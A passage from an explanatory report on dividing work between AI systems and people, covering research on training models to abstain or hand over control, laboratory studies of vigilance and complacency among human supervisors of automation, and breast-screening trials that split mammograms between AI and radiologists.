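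In the game Minesweeper, where a player uncovers squares and loses on hitting a mine, the fallback is to avoid mines without finishing the board. A 4-billion-parameter model trained without a reward for the fallback won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. When trained with a fallback reward of c = 0.5, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. Caution may have helped it win by keeping it in positions where it could still finish. The model trained without the fallback reward made most of its errors late in the game, when a reckless move was often its only remaining chance of earning a reward.

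### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Tsvilodub and colleagues took a different approach, based on the finding that models continue reasoning after identifying missing information. In a small experiment, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, whereas the models tended to write more when there was no answer. The team therefore designed a reward that penalises reasoning after the first mention of the missing information. A model that mentions it in sentence 5, writes 15 more sentences and then correctly abstains earns 0.625, rather than the 1 it would earn by stopping at sentence 5.

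After training, three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion abstained on unanswerable questions more often, by roughly 15 to 18 percentage points on average. Their reasoning became 44% shorter, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points.

Shorter reasoning cannot fully explain the better abstention. The team also tried rewarding accuracy alone, counting a correct abstention as a success. This improved abstention too, although the models' reasoning stayed almost as long as before. Much of the benefit may therefore come from including unanswerable questions in training and rewarding models for abstaining on them. A simple penalty on length also improved abstention but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 9 points.

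### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Most of these gains appeared on new examples of familiar kinds of task. Tsvilodub and colleagues drew their training and test questions from the same two collections, and the AIME problems are similar in kind to GracefulRL's training problems. A workplace exception may differ much more from anything in training.

Some of the methods partly carry over to unfamiliar questions. On six unfamiliar sets, Damani and colleagues' model had an average calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning. The model's error on familiar questions was only 0.03. Its ranking score hardly changed, at 0.68 compared with 0.69. Such a model's confidence could therefore still help an office choose which unfamiliar cases to hand over, but the stated percentages would be too unreliable for the cost rule.

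Arora and colleagues tested their maths-trained model on AbstentionBench, which includes questions on history, medicine and geography. On a combined score that accounts for both missed and unnecessary abstentions, with a maximum of 1, the model scored 0.677 at its most cautious setting and 0.472 at a less cautious one, while a standard model of the same size scored 0.590. Some of the caution learned on maths evidently transfers when the model is instructed to be cautious. The team did not test coding agents or other long tasks. The program that Nguyen and colleagues trained on internal signals also worked on benchmarks not used in its training.

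All of these transfer tests use single questions. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to a hand-off during work, using a benchmark called YRC-Bench. An agent that has mastered its training tasks enters a changed environment, such as a larger maze, a harder video game or a robot task with blocks of different colours. At every step, a rule decides whether the agent or an expert takes control, and the rule can later return control to the agent. The expert is a program, and each step it takes lowers the agent's score. At the largest penalty, an agent that handed over every step would score about zero. The designers of the rule cannot practise with the expert or in the new environment.

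The team chose among possible rules by testing them in a simulation on the training tasks, with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. This requires a rough idea of how well the agent will perform in the new environment, and the team left out environments where it could not make the simulation realistic enough.

Danesh and colleagues compared, in 19 environments, 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand over control. Some methods handed over when the agent's confidence was low, and others when a detector classified the situation as unfamiliar. No method came first in more than three environments. Handing over at random, at a frequency set by the rehearsal, often matched or beat the more elaborate methods. The confidence methods clearly beat the detector in 10 environments.

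When the team let a neural network practise in the new environments with the expert present, it did substantially better than the best ordinary method in 10 of the 19, which shows that better timing was possible. In 15 environments, such networks did better when given direct observations of the surroundings than when given only the agent's internal signals. An agent trained only to work alone apparently does not develop a strong internal signal of when it needs help.

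These agents were small and specialised, so the results do not directly measure what a current language model would do. The simulated expert was always available, for a fixed penalty. But the random rule is a useful comparison for any workplace. If a machine's requests for help lead to no better results than the same number of hand-offs at random times, the requests give no useful information about when it needs help.

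## Laboratory experiments on people who supervise machines

If a machine signals for help at the wrong moments, its supervisor has to catch the exceptions it misses. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation makes people worse at this job. She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators watch instruments and step in when something goes wrong. Designers often regarded these operators as unreliable and tried to eliminate them, but still left them every task nobody knew how to automate.

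The argument contains four predictions:

- People cannot watch for rare events for long.
- A person who takes over suddenly lacks a picture of the current state. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.
- Unused skills decay. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After long enough as a monitor, the first may perform like the second.
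- A person cannot check in real time a machine that was installed because it decides better. If human judgement was not good enough for the decisions, the supervisor has no standard for telling which of them to accept.

Bainbridge drew on other people's experiments and on knowledge of industry, but did not test the predictions. Testing the third prediction requires studies that follow people for months or years, so laboratory experiments bear mostly on the first two.

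### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more submarines as their watch went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the resulting test. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step per second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or on about 1% of steps, and participants had to report each skip. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

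Participants missed more skips after the first half-hour, and performance stayed low for the rest of the session. A break restored it completely. In one version, participants were also waiting for a telephone message. It came after an hour and urged them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Warning participants that more skips would come during a certain period made no difference.

The size of the decline matters for Bainbridge's first prediction. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, Mackworth's participants became about 10% less accurate after 30 minutes and then declined more slowly. A historical review, *The vigilance decrement* (2025), reproduces curves from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. Detections fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to a little over 50% in the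 other two. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. That is too strong if it means that people stop noticing signals, since participants still caught more than half of them. But they missed between a quarter and a half, which would make a person unreliable as the final safeguard.

The decline also depends on the task. In one experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who monitored three displays got worse from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. People generally do better with sounds than with sights, and with longer signals, up to about four seconds. In a 1958 experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced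 the decline.

### Why rare faults are easy to miss

Observers can miss signals because they are tired, but also because they require more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory calls the amount of evidence they require their criterion, and separates it from their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell a signal from a non-signal. A stricter criterion produces fewer false alarms and more misses, even if sensitivity stays the same.

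In 1969, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun tested how the rarity of a target affects its detection. Every two seconds, participants saw a row of six discs and had to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of such rows varied from 2% to 36% between conditions. *The vigilance decrement* reports that correct detections and false alarms both increased with that share. People who saw few targets were less willing to report one.

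An invented inspector shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each item gives the inspector an impression that can be expressed as a number. The numbers average 0 for sound items and 2 for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity d′, here 2. If r is the share of faulty items, an inspector who wants to make as few errors as possible should flag an item when its number exceeds

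d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln((1 − r)/r).

When 36% of the items are faulty, the threshold is 1.29 and the inspector catches 76% of the faults. When 2% are faulty, the threshold rises to 2.95 and the inspector catches only 17%, even though the inspector's eyesight is the same and there is no fatigue. This inspector treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 49 times as bad, the best threshold when 2% are faulty falls to 1. The inspector then catches 84% of the faults but also flags 16% of the sound items, or about 157 in every 1,000 items inspected.

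Researchers still disagree about why performance falls *during* a watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that many studies found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, with sensitivity falling only in very demanding tasks. *The vigilance decrement* adds that people may stop attending for part of the time. This can look like a loss of sensitivity. An observer who normally catches 80% of the signals and gives false alarms on 5% of the other events, but daydreams for a quarter of the watch, will catch 60% and give false alarms on 3.75%. The standard calculation then puts d′ at 2.0, down from 2.5, although the observer detects signals as well as before when paying attention.

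If people miss signals because they are daydreaming, they need breaks or an alarm they cannot avoid hearing. Experience with more frequent signals might instead help people whose criterion for reporting a signal is too strict. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who practised with frequent signals later did better than people who practised with rare ones, however often signals then appeared. An employer could therefore add extra faults to training. Bainbridge warned against making the computer itself fail more often to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting it.

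### Complacency

Most supervisors have other work that competes with the machine for their attention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this with 40 participants and a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants steered by hand to follow a target and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to notice any malfunction the routine missed. In four 30-minute sessions, the share of malfunctions the routine caught was constantly low, constantly high, or switched between low and high every ten minutes.

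After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability detected its failures much less often than those whose routine alternated in reliability. People have little reason to look again at a machine that has behaved the same way for a long time. The experiment compared constant with changing reliability, not high with low, as the summary people often give, "reliable machines make people complacent", suggests.

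When participants had nothing to do except monitor the systems, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was, so a general inability to pay attention is an unlikely explanation. When they also had to handle the steering and the fuel, they apparently gave their attention to those tasks, which needed it all the time. That can be sensible, because checking a routine that rarely fails usually brings no benefit. But the supervisor has to judge from experience how rarely it fails, and a long quiet period looks the same whether the routine is working or is missing faults that nobody has noticed.

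### Taking over without a picture of the situation

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge's second prediction is that automation reduces this awareness, so people cope worse when the machine fails.

Testing this requires comparing systems that automate more and less of the same task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a hope behind such experiments, that intermediate levels of automation would keep people involved and preserve their awareness. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise a 2014 meta-analysis in which some of them pooled 18 experiments. The degree of automation (DOA) rises when a machine takes more responsibility at any stage of a task, or when it takes on later stages.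 The stages run from gathering information and analysing it to choosing an action and carrying it out. In the lumberjack effect, which the researchers compare to taller trees falling harder, more automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails.

The original experimenters reported their results in too many different ways for the team to pool effect sizes by the standard method. The team therefore ranked the systems within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if the measure rose with every increase in automation and −1 if it fell with every increase.

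| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the machine fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages fit the trade-off, but individual experiments varied. One of the 18 used an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, to automate a navigation task. When the system failed, participants with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. But of the 11 experiments on situation awareness, four found no effect of automation and two found an improvement. The pooled measure of situation awareness also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice from the machine, as signs of low awareness, so it is weak evidence that low awareness causes such errors.

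The trade-off was steepest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In six experiments that compared automation on either side of this change, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. The second figure is less reliable because only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a failure. Still, it suggests that people who must be able to take over should keep some part in deciding what to do. The meta-analysis found no intermediate level of automation that gave the benefits without the drawbacks.

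Rank correlations do not measure the size of the benefits and harms, which a designer needs to know. Suppose a higher degree of automation gains 1 unit of benefit on every routine case but makes each failure 500 units worse, because the supervisor copes less well. The higher degree is worthwhile if the machine fails less than about once in 500 cases. The same trade-off can therefore justify full automation in a warehouse and rule it out in a cockpit.

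### Experiments with licensed operators

Most of the evidence for the trade-off came from novices, and experts may not lose situation awareness so easily. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, with different degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose with automation, though it was predicted to fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

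Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the effect. The automation was a computerised system that helped crews follow procedures. In the "failure" condition, a valve in the plant failed to close, but the procedure system kept working, which would be expected to make the fault easier to manage. A proper test would have made the procedure system stop or suggest a wrong step.

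They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, in which operators were asked which parameters were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the two sides of the trade-off. Each counterbalanced condition had eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a real difference. When asked directly, the operators reported more problems with being "out of the loop" when there was more automation, which is what the lumberjack effect predicts.

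The objection about the valve is the most important one, but it also helps clarify what the experiment can show. A broken valve is an exception in the plant, and the crews handled it no worse with more automation. A wrong instruction that a procedure system gives without warning is a missed exception. The simulator results are reassuring about the first kind of problem but provide little evidence about the second. Real failures can combine the two, as when a faulty sensor feeds false data to a control system that otherwise works as designed.

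This dispute rests on a disagreement about method. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in an earlier exchange that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that the behaviour of complex ones is essentially unpredictable. They preferred to develop design principles from observations of complex work. Wickens and colleagues accept that too few experiments have used professionals in realistic settings, and they regard the question as open. That seems right, because a study with eight crews per condition is too small to overturn the laboratory results, and experiments on novices at a desktop task cannot establish how well a licensed crew will cope.

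### Drivers who resume control

Someone supervising an automated car has much less time to step in than an operator at most industrial plants. At 108 km/h, a car travels 90 metres in three seconds. Some systems require the driver to watch the road throughout. Others let the driver do something else, as long as they can take over on request. When that request comes, the driver has to work out what the traffic is doing again as well as find the controls.

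In one experiment, an alarm warned drivers of an imminent collision. They responded much later when the car had been driving itself than when they had been driving. They may have lost track of the traffic, or they may have trusted the alarm and waited for it. A manufacturer could help drivers who rely on the alarm by making it sound earlier, but drivers who have lost track of the traffic also need time and information after it sounds.

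Response time does not measure the quality of the response. Suppose one driver brakes hard after 1.5 seconds without checking the mirror, and another takes 3 seconds, sees a lorry close behind and steers into an empty lane. A ranking by speed puts the first driver ahead, even if the lorry then hits the car. Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators, who have only minimal information to go on when they act quickly. Experiments therefore need to record what drivers do next, such as how sharply they brake or steer and how close they come to other vehicles.

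Findings on attention before a takeover are less consistent than the prediction implies. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed results from studies of cars that steer and control their speed under the driver's supervision. Some studies found an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving. Some, but not all, found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

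### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge treated the problems as reasons to design the work differently. If people cannot watch for rare events, an automatic alarm should detect them, with a second alarm in case the first fails. Large numbers of flashing lights only confuse people, so the alarm system should help them analyse the fault. Making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

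The machine should also fail obviously. An automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks, for example, a controller that steadily opens a valve keeps the level normal, and the operator sees nothing wrong until the valve can open no further. Bainbridge therefore wanted machines to report unusual control movements as well as unusual results.

When an operator doesn't know the current state of the process, the remedy depends on how much time there is. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. If the process can safely run for several more minutes, a person can work out what is happening and then act. Failures that unfold within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. When the time available is between seconds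 and several minutes, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic.

Operators could maintain their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that is impossible, they need a simulator. A simple one can teach them how the process behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should also teach general strategies for solving problems. Systems in which operators intervene least may need the most spending on training, because those operators learn least from daily work.

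Another remedy is to give people help only when they need it. In experiments that Bainbridge reviews, people controlled a single process better by hand, but in a complex cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot. One computer aid took over decisions when one other task was waiting and the person was steering by hand, or when three were waiting and an autopilot was steering. Such an aid must show which tasks it has taken over. Otherwise, the person and the machine may each leave a task to the other, as happens in human teams with unclear responsibilities.

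Bainbridge had only a partial answer for the fourth prediction. If a person has to check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must decide by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even if better methods exist. The machine then loses some of the performance that justified using it. A person who cannot follow the details can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

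### Checking the output of AI systems

Mackworth's participants saw each item for one second, whereas people who review an AI system's text, code or payments can usually stop and think. The half-hour limit therefore probably does not apply unchanged to these reviewers. Rarity probably still affects them, because its effect comes from how people weigh evidence and does not require boredom or haste.

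If the invented inspector checks 1,000 AI outputs and 36% contain an error, the inspector misses about 86 of the 360 errors. If the AI improves and only 2% contain an error, the inspector misses about 17 of 20. A better machine can therefore make its supervisor look worse even though fewer errors get through. This assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to spot as before. If the machine has stopped making the obvious ones, the inspector's sensitivity will also fall.

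Reviewers are likely to become complacent too when they have other work to do, as the participants in the flight simulation did. Not having followed the work should be a mild problem when reviewing a single payment and a worse one when reviewing an agent that has worked for hours, since the reviewer has to reconstruct what the agent did and why. The remedy is to allow enough time, since no alarm forces the reviewer to decide within seconds.

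Bainbridge's fourth prediction fits this work best. Bainbridge cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Suppose a job takes a person 10 minutes, checking the machine's version takes 6, and the person has to redo one job in five. The average is then 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 8 minutes. If checking takes 9 minutes, the average rises to 11, a minute longer than doing the job without the machine. A reviewer under pressure can save time by checking less thoroughly, but the loss in accuracy will not be apparent until someone finds the missed errors.

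### From short experiments to years of service

The conditions of these experiments bias their results, and not all in the same direction. Mackworth's pointer skipped 36 times an hour, whereas a real machine may run for months without a serious failure. Rarer signals are harder to catch, so the experiments probably understate how many failures people miss at work. Experimenters also tend to stage several failures in one session. People often miss the first and then become more alert, so an average over all of them overstates how likely people are to catch the first failure in years.

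Other features of these experiments make people look worse than they would be at work. In 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, the participants were students. They had little time to learn the task, and little depended on the outcome. Experimenters also often place failures at random, so participants cannot learn when to expect them, as professionals often can. A pilot, for example, may know that a certain system is unreliable in icy conditions and watch it more closely there.

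Experimenters cannot easily remove the first bias in a laboratory. If a machine fails once in 1,000 hours, observing the first failure for each of 100 people would take about 100,000 hours of supervised work. Experimenters therefore have to make failures more frequent, which changes the expectation they want to study.

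## Medical trials that split cases between AI and doctors

Breast screening avoids this difficulty. Cancer is rare among the women screened, but programmes examine so many of them that researchers can count real misses without simulating any. Most European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. With only about 5 to 10 cancers in every 1,000 women, the radiologists spend nearly all their time confirming that healthy women are healthy. A machine that reliably recognised even half of the normal mammograms would save them a great deal of work.

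Later events also help to show who was right. If a screening programme clears a woman who has a tumour, the tumour may be found before her next appointment. Doctors call this an interval cancer. Checking for these cancers takes years, and it misses tumours that grow too slowly to cause symptoms between appointments.

Researchers have studied three main ways of dividing the scans:

- AI sorts scans by risk. One radiologist reads the lower-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones.
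- AI clears low-risk scans alone, and radiologists read the rest.
- AI decides the cases in which it is confident, whether they look normal or suspicious, and refers the uncertain ones to radiologists. This is known as decision referral.

### The MASAI trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested sorting by risk at four sites. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women, just after their mammograms, to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

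In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored up to 9, and two read each of the 7.2% that scored 10. On scans that scored 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists were instructed to reveal these marks only after reading the scan themselves. A radiologist read every scan in the trial and the program never determined a result, so its coverage was zero.

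| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings, and the radiologists found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, a measure listed in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a 12% reduction that could be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI support would not raise this rate by more than 20%.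 They narrowly succeeded, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. About two thirds of the rise came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from the 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have surfaced before the next round, the AI group should have had about 17 interval cancers instead of 82. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably either were caught very early or would never have caused harm. Treating a harmless cancer injures the patient without benefit. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer, which is reassuring. The next screening round would be a better test, because fewer dangerous cancers should turn up in the AI group if the radiologists caught them early.

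Several things may explain why one radiologist with AI did better than two without it, and the trial cannot separate them. The marks may have drawn attention to tumours that people overlook. The radiologists also saw the risk score before they read the scan. Hernström and colleagues intended this to make them more willing to report cancer in high-risk scans and less willing in low-risk ones. They were deliberately using the same shift in criterion that made the invented inspector miss rare faults.

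The radiologists had instructions to call back every woman whose scan the program ranked in roughly the riskiest 1%, unless the alarm was obviously false, but they called back only 38.9% of these women.

### When no radiologist reads the low-risk scans

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, used the same version of Transpara to test a bolder split of cases. According to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the trial included 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Under the AI strategy, the program cleared the low-risk scans, about two thirds of the total, and two radiologists read each of the others with AI support. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but the share of women called back also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%.

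The Córdoba strategy called back about six extra healthy women for every extra cancer it found. In MASAI, 76 extra cancers came with only seven extra false alarms. The extra false alarms in Córdoba must have come from the scans that radiologists read with AI support, because nobody calls back a woman whose scan the program has cleared without a reading.

ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, an account by Transpara's maker, reports that every scan also went through standard double reading. This made the trial safer, because no woman depended on the program alone, and let the researchers compare both strategies on the same scans. A cancer that the program and both radiologists missed could appear only later, as an interval cancer.

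*Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 Swedish study in which Karin Dembrower and colleagues applied an AI system to old scans from 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without. They assigned the scans with the lowest scores to a "no radiologist" stream and concluded that AI might halve the human workload. They also proposed extra tests for women whom radiologists had cleared but whose AI score was high. A recent trial, ScreenTrustMRI, tried this using MRI scans. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that, among women with normal mammograms and a high AI risk score, the rate of "early detection failure" in those who had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate in those who did not.

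### Decision referral, from old records to live use

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Christian Leibig and colleagues, 2022) simulated decision referral on old German mammograms. The AI decided the scans that it scored below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and the original radiologist's decision counted for those in between. Over all the scans, the AI was less accurate than the average radiologist, but it was more accurate on the scans where it was confident. The combination therefore beat the radiologists by 2.6 percentage points in sensitivity and 1.0 in specificity, with the AI deciding 63% of the scans.

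In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at Google described CoDoC, a system that takes the doctor's accuracy into account, as learning to defer does. For each past case, it needs only the AI's score, the doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis. From these it estimates whether the AI or the doctor is more reliable at each score, and it defers to the doctor where the doctor is more reliable. On old British mammograms, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false alarms than double reading without missing more cancers, and it reduced the doctors' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of the five AI systems tested.

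When only the AI finds a scan in old records suspicious, nobody knows whether the woman had cancer at the time, because she never had further tests. Old records also cannot show how radiologists would behave if they no longer read the easy scans. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, mentions this limitation in its report on an earlier simulation from Córdoba.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the PRAIM study, which tested decision referral in live use at 12 German screening sites and analysed data from 461,818 women. The program tagged 57% of the scans as normal, but radiologists still read them. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the program rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. After statistical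 adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, and they called back about the same share of women in both groups.

The adjustment matters because PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software. Some used it for the scans tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the others, which left the AI group with fewer cancers to find. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a gain of 8% instead of 18%. Eisemann and colleagues give good reasons for their correction and checked it in several ways, but MASAI needed no such correction because it was randomised.

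PRAIM also helps show what people add by reading scans that a machine tags as normal. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 such scans. With two readings per scan, averaging 39 seconds each, they spent about 170 hours reading for every cancer they found, compared with less than two and a half hours among the other scans. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, the gain in detection would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%, and the programme would have called back 15% fewer women than standard reading did.

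However, there may have been more than 20 cancers to find. The program also rated the control group's scans, without showing the radiologists the result. The radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 scans that the program rated normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The numbers are small, and the groups were not random. But the difference is consistent with complacency, since a radiologist who has just seen the word "normal" may look less carefully. If so, having people read every scan the machine has cleared provides less protection than it appears to.

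### Sharing a case or assigning it

In MASAI, AITIC and PRAIM, radiologists used AI on at least some of the scans they read. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz questioned this practice in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In their experiments, professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses improved when the predictions were confident and got worse when the predictions were uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their diagnoses.

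Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and wrongly treated it as independent evidence even though the AI had looked at the same image. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and the radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. If the AI then reports the disease because of the same shadow, the probability is still 31%, but a radiologist who counts the shadow twice will reach odds of 16:9, or 64%.

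Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that cases should usually go either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. Their argument holds even if the AI isn't better overall, as long as somebody can tell in advance which cases each should take, and sharing a case takes the doctor's time without improving the decision much.

Radiologists in live screening also seem to give AI's findings too little weight. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on an analysis by Dembrower and colleagues of a large European screening trial. Radiologists were less likely to call back a woman when AI had flagged her scan than when colleagues had, so the programme may have missed some cancers.

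The problem also occurs outside radiology. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. This may be because people who are good at a task can also judge when to overrule the machine.

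The meta-analysis does not contradict MASAI, because the two results rest on different comparisons. MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and Vaccaro and colleagues also found that AI helped people on that comparison. MASAI had no group of women whose scans were read by AI alone, so the trial cannot show whether the radiologist improved on the program. The meta-analysis is also not evidence against dividing cases, because in nearly all its experiments a person made every final decision after seeing the AI's output.

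The screening results suggest that how much radiologists contribute depends on the scan. On scans that AI rated normal, they found few additional cancers, at great expense. They seem to have contributed a lot on the riskiest scans. In MASAI, they dismissed more than 60% of the program's strongest warnings, and calling back all those women would have meant many more false alarms.

### Other scanners and other populations

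A randomised trial measures a whole arrangement, including how radiologists react to the program and what happens when it breaks down. In MASAI, 342 women in the AI group received standard reading because the software failed, and the researchers still counted them in that group. Because women were assigned to groups at random, the difference in outcomes is strong evidence about the arrangement itself, which testing the program on stored images could not provide.

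Results also depend on the setting. MASAI used one AI system and one manufacturer's scanners, in a programme that calls back only about 2% of women. In Córdoba, detection and recalls both rose with ordinary mammograms but changed little with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of X-ray. In the simulation *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway*, AI handled the prostate MRI scans it could classify with high confidence. With the same limit on lost specificity, this reduced radiologists' work by 20% at one centre, 10% at another and not at all at a third.

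De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, found that an AI system flagged about three times as many women after a routine software upgrade to the scanners as before. It would have called back 47.7% of women, so they had to reset its threshold to lower the rate to 13.0%.

Google met a similar problem when it ran its mammography AI in the background at 12 sites in London, as a possible replacement for one of the two readers. The study did not test CoDoC's rule for deferring. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues had set the AI's threshold with scans from 2016 (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). In 2023, the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still ranked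 the scans as well as before, with a ranking score of 0.98, but a given score no longer meant the same thing. A new threshold reduced the share of women it flagged to 6.7% and 10%.

Researchers cannot run a randomised trial for every scanner and every way of using AI. The GEMINI study in Scotland combined live use with simulation to compare 17 ways of using AI on scans from 10,889 women. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main approach could find 10.4% more cancers and reduce the number of readings by up to 31%. In the live part, radiologists re-examined 1,345 scans that only the AI had flagged, called back 55 women and found 11 cancers. The reduction in readings was simulated, on the assumption that radiologists would read just as well under the new arrangement. The hospital also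 paused changes to its scanners during the study, which few hospitals could do for long. About a tenth of the scans fell outside the AI's intended use, so it could not read them.

A much larger trial has now begun in England. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment is under way. A trial this large can measure effects on rarer kinds of cancer, but three years is too short to detect some slower changes, such as radiologists losing skill.

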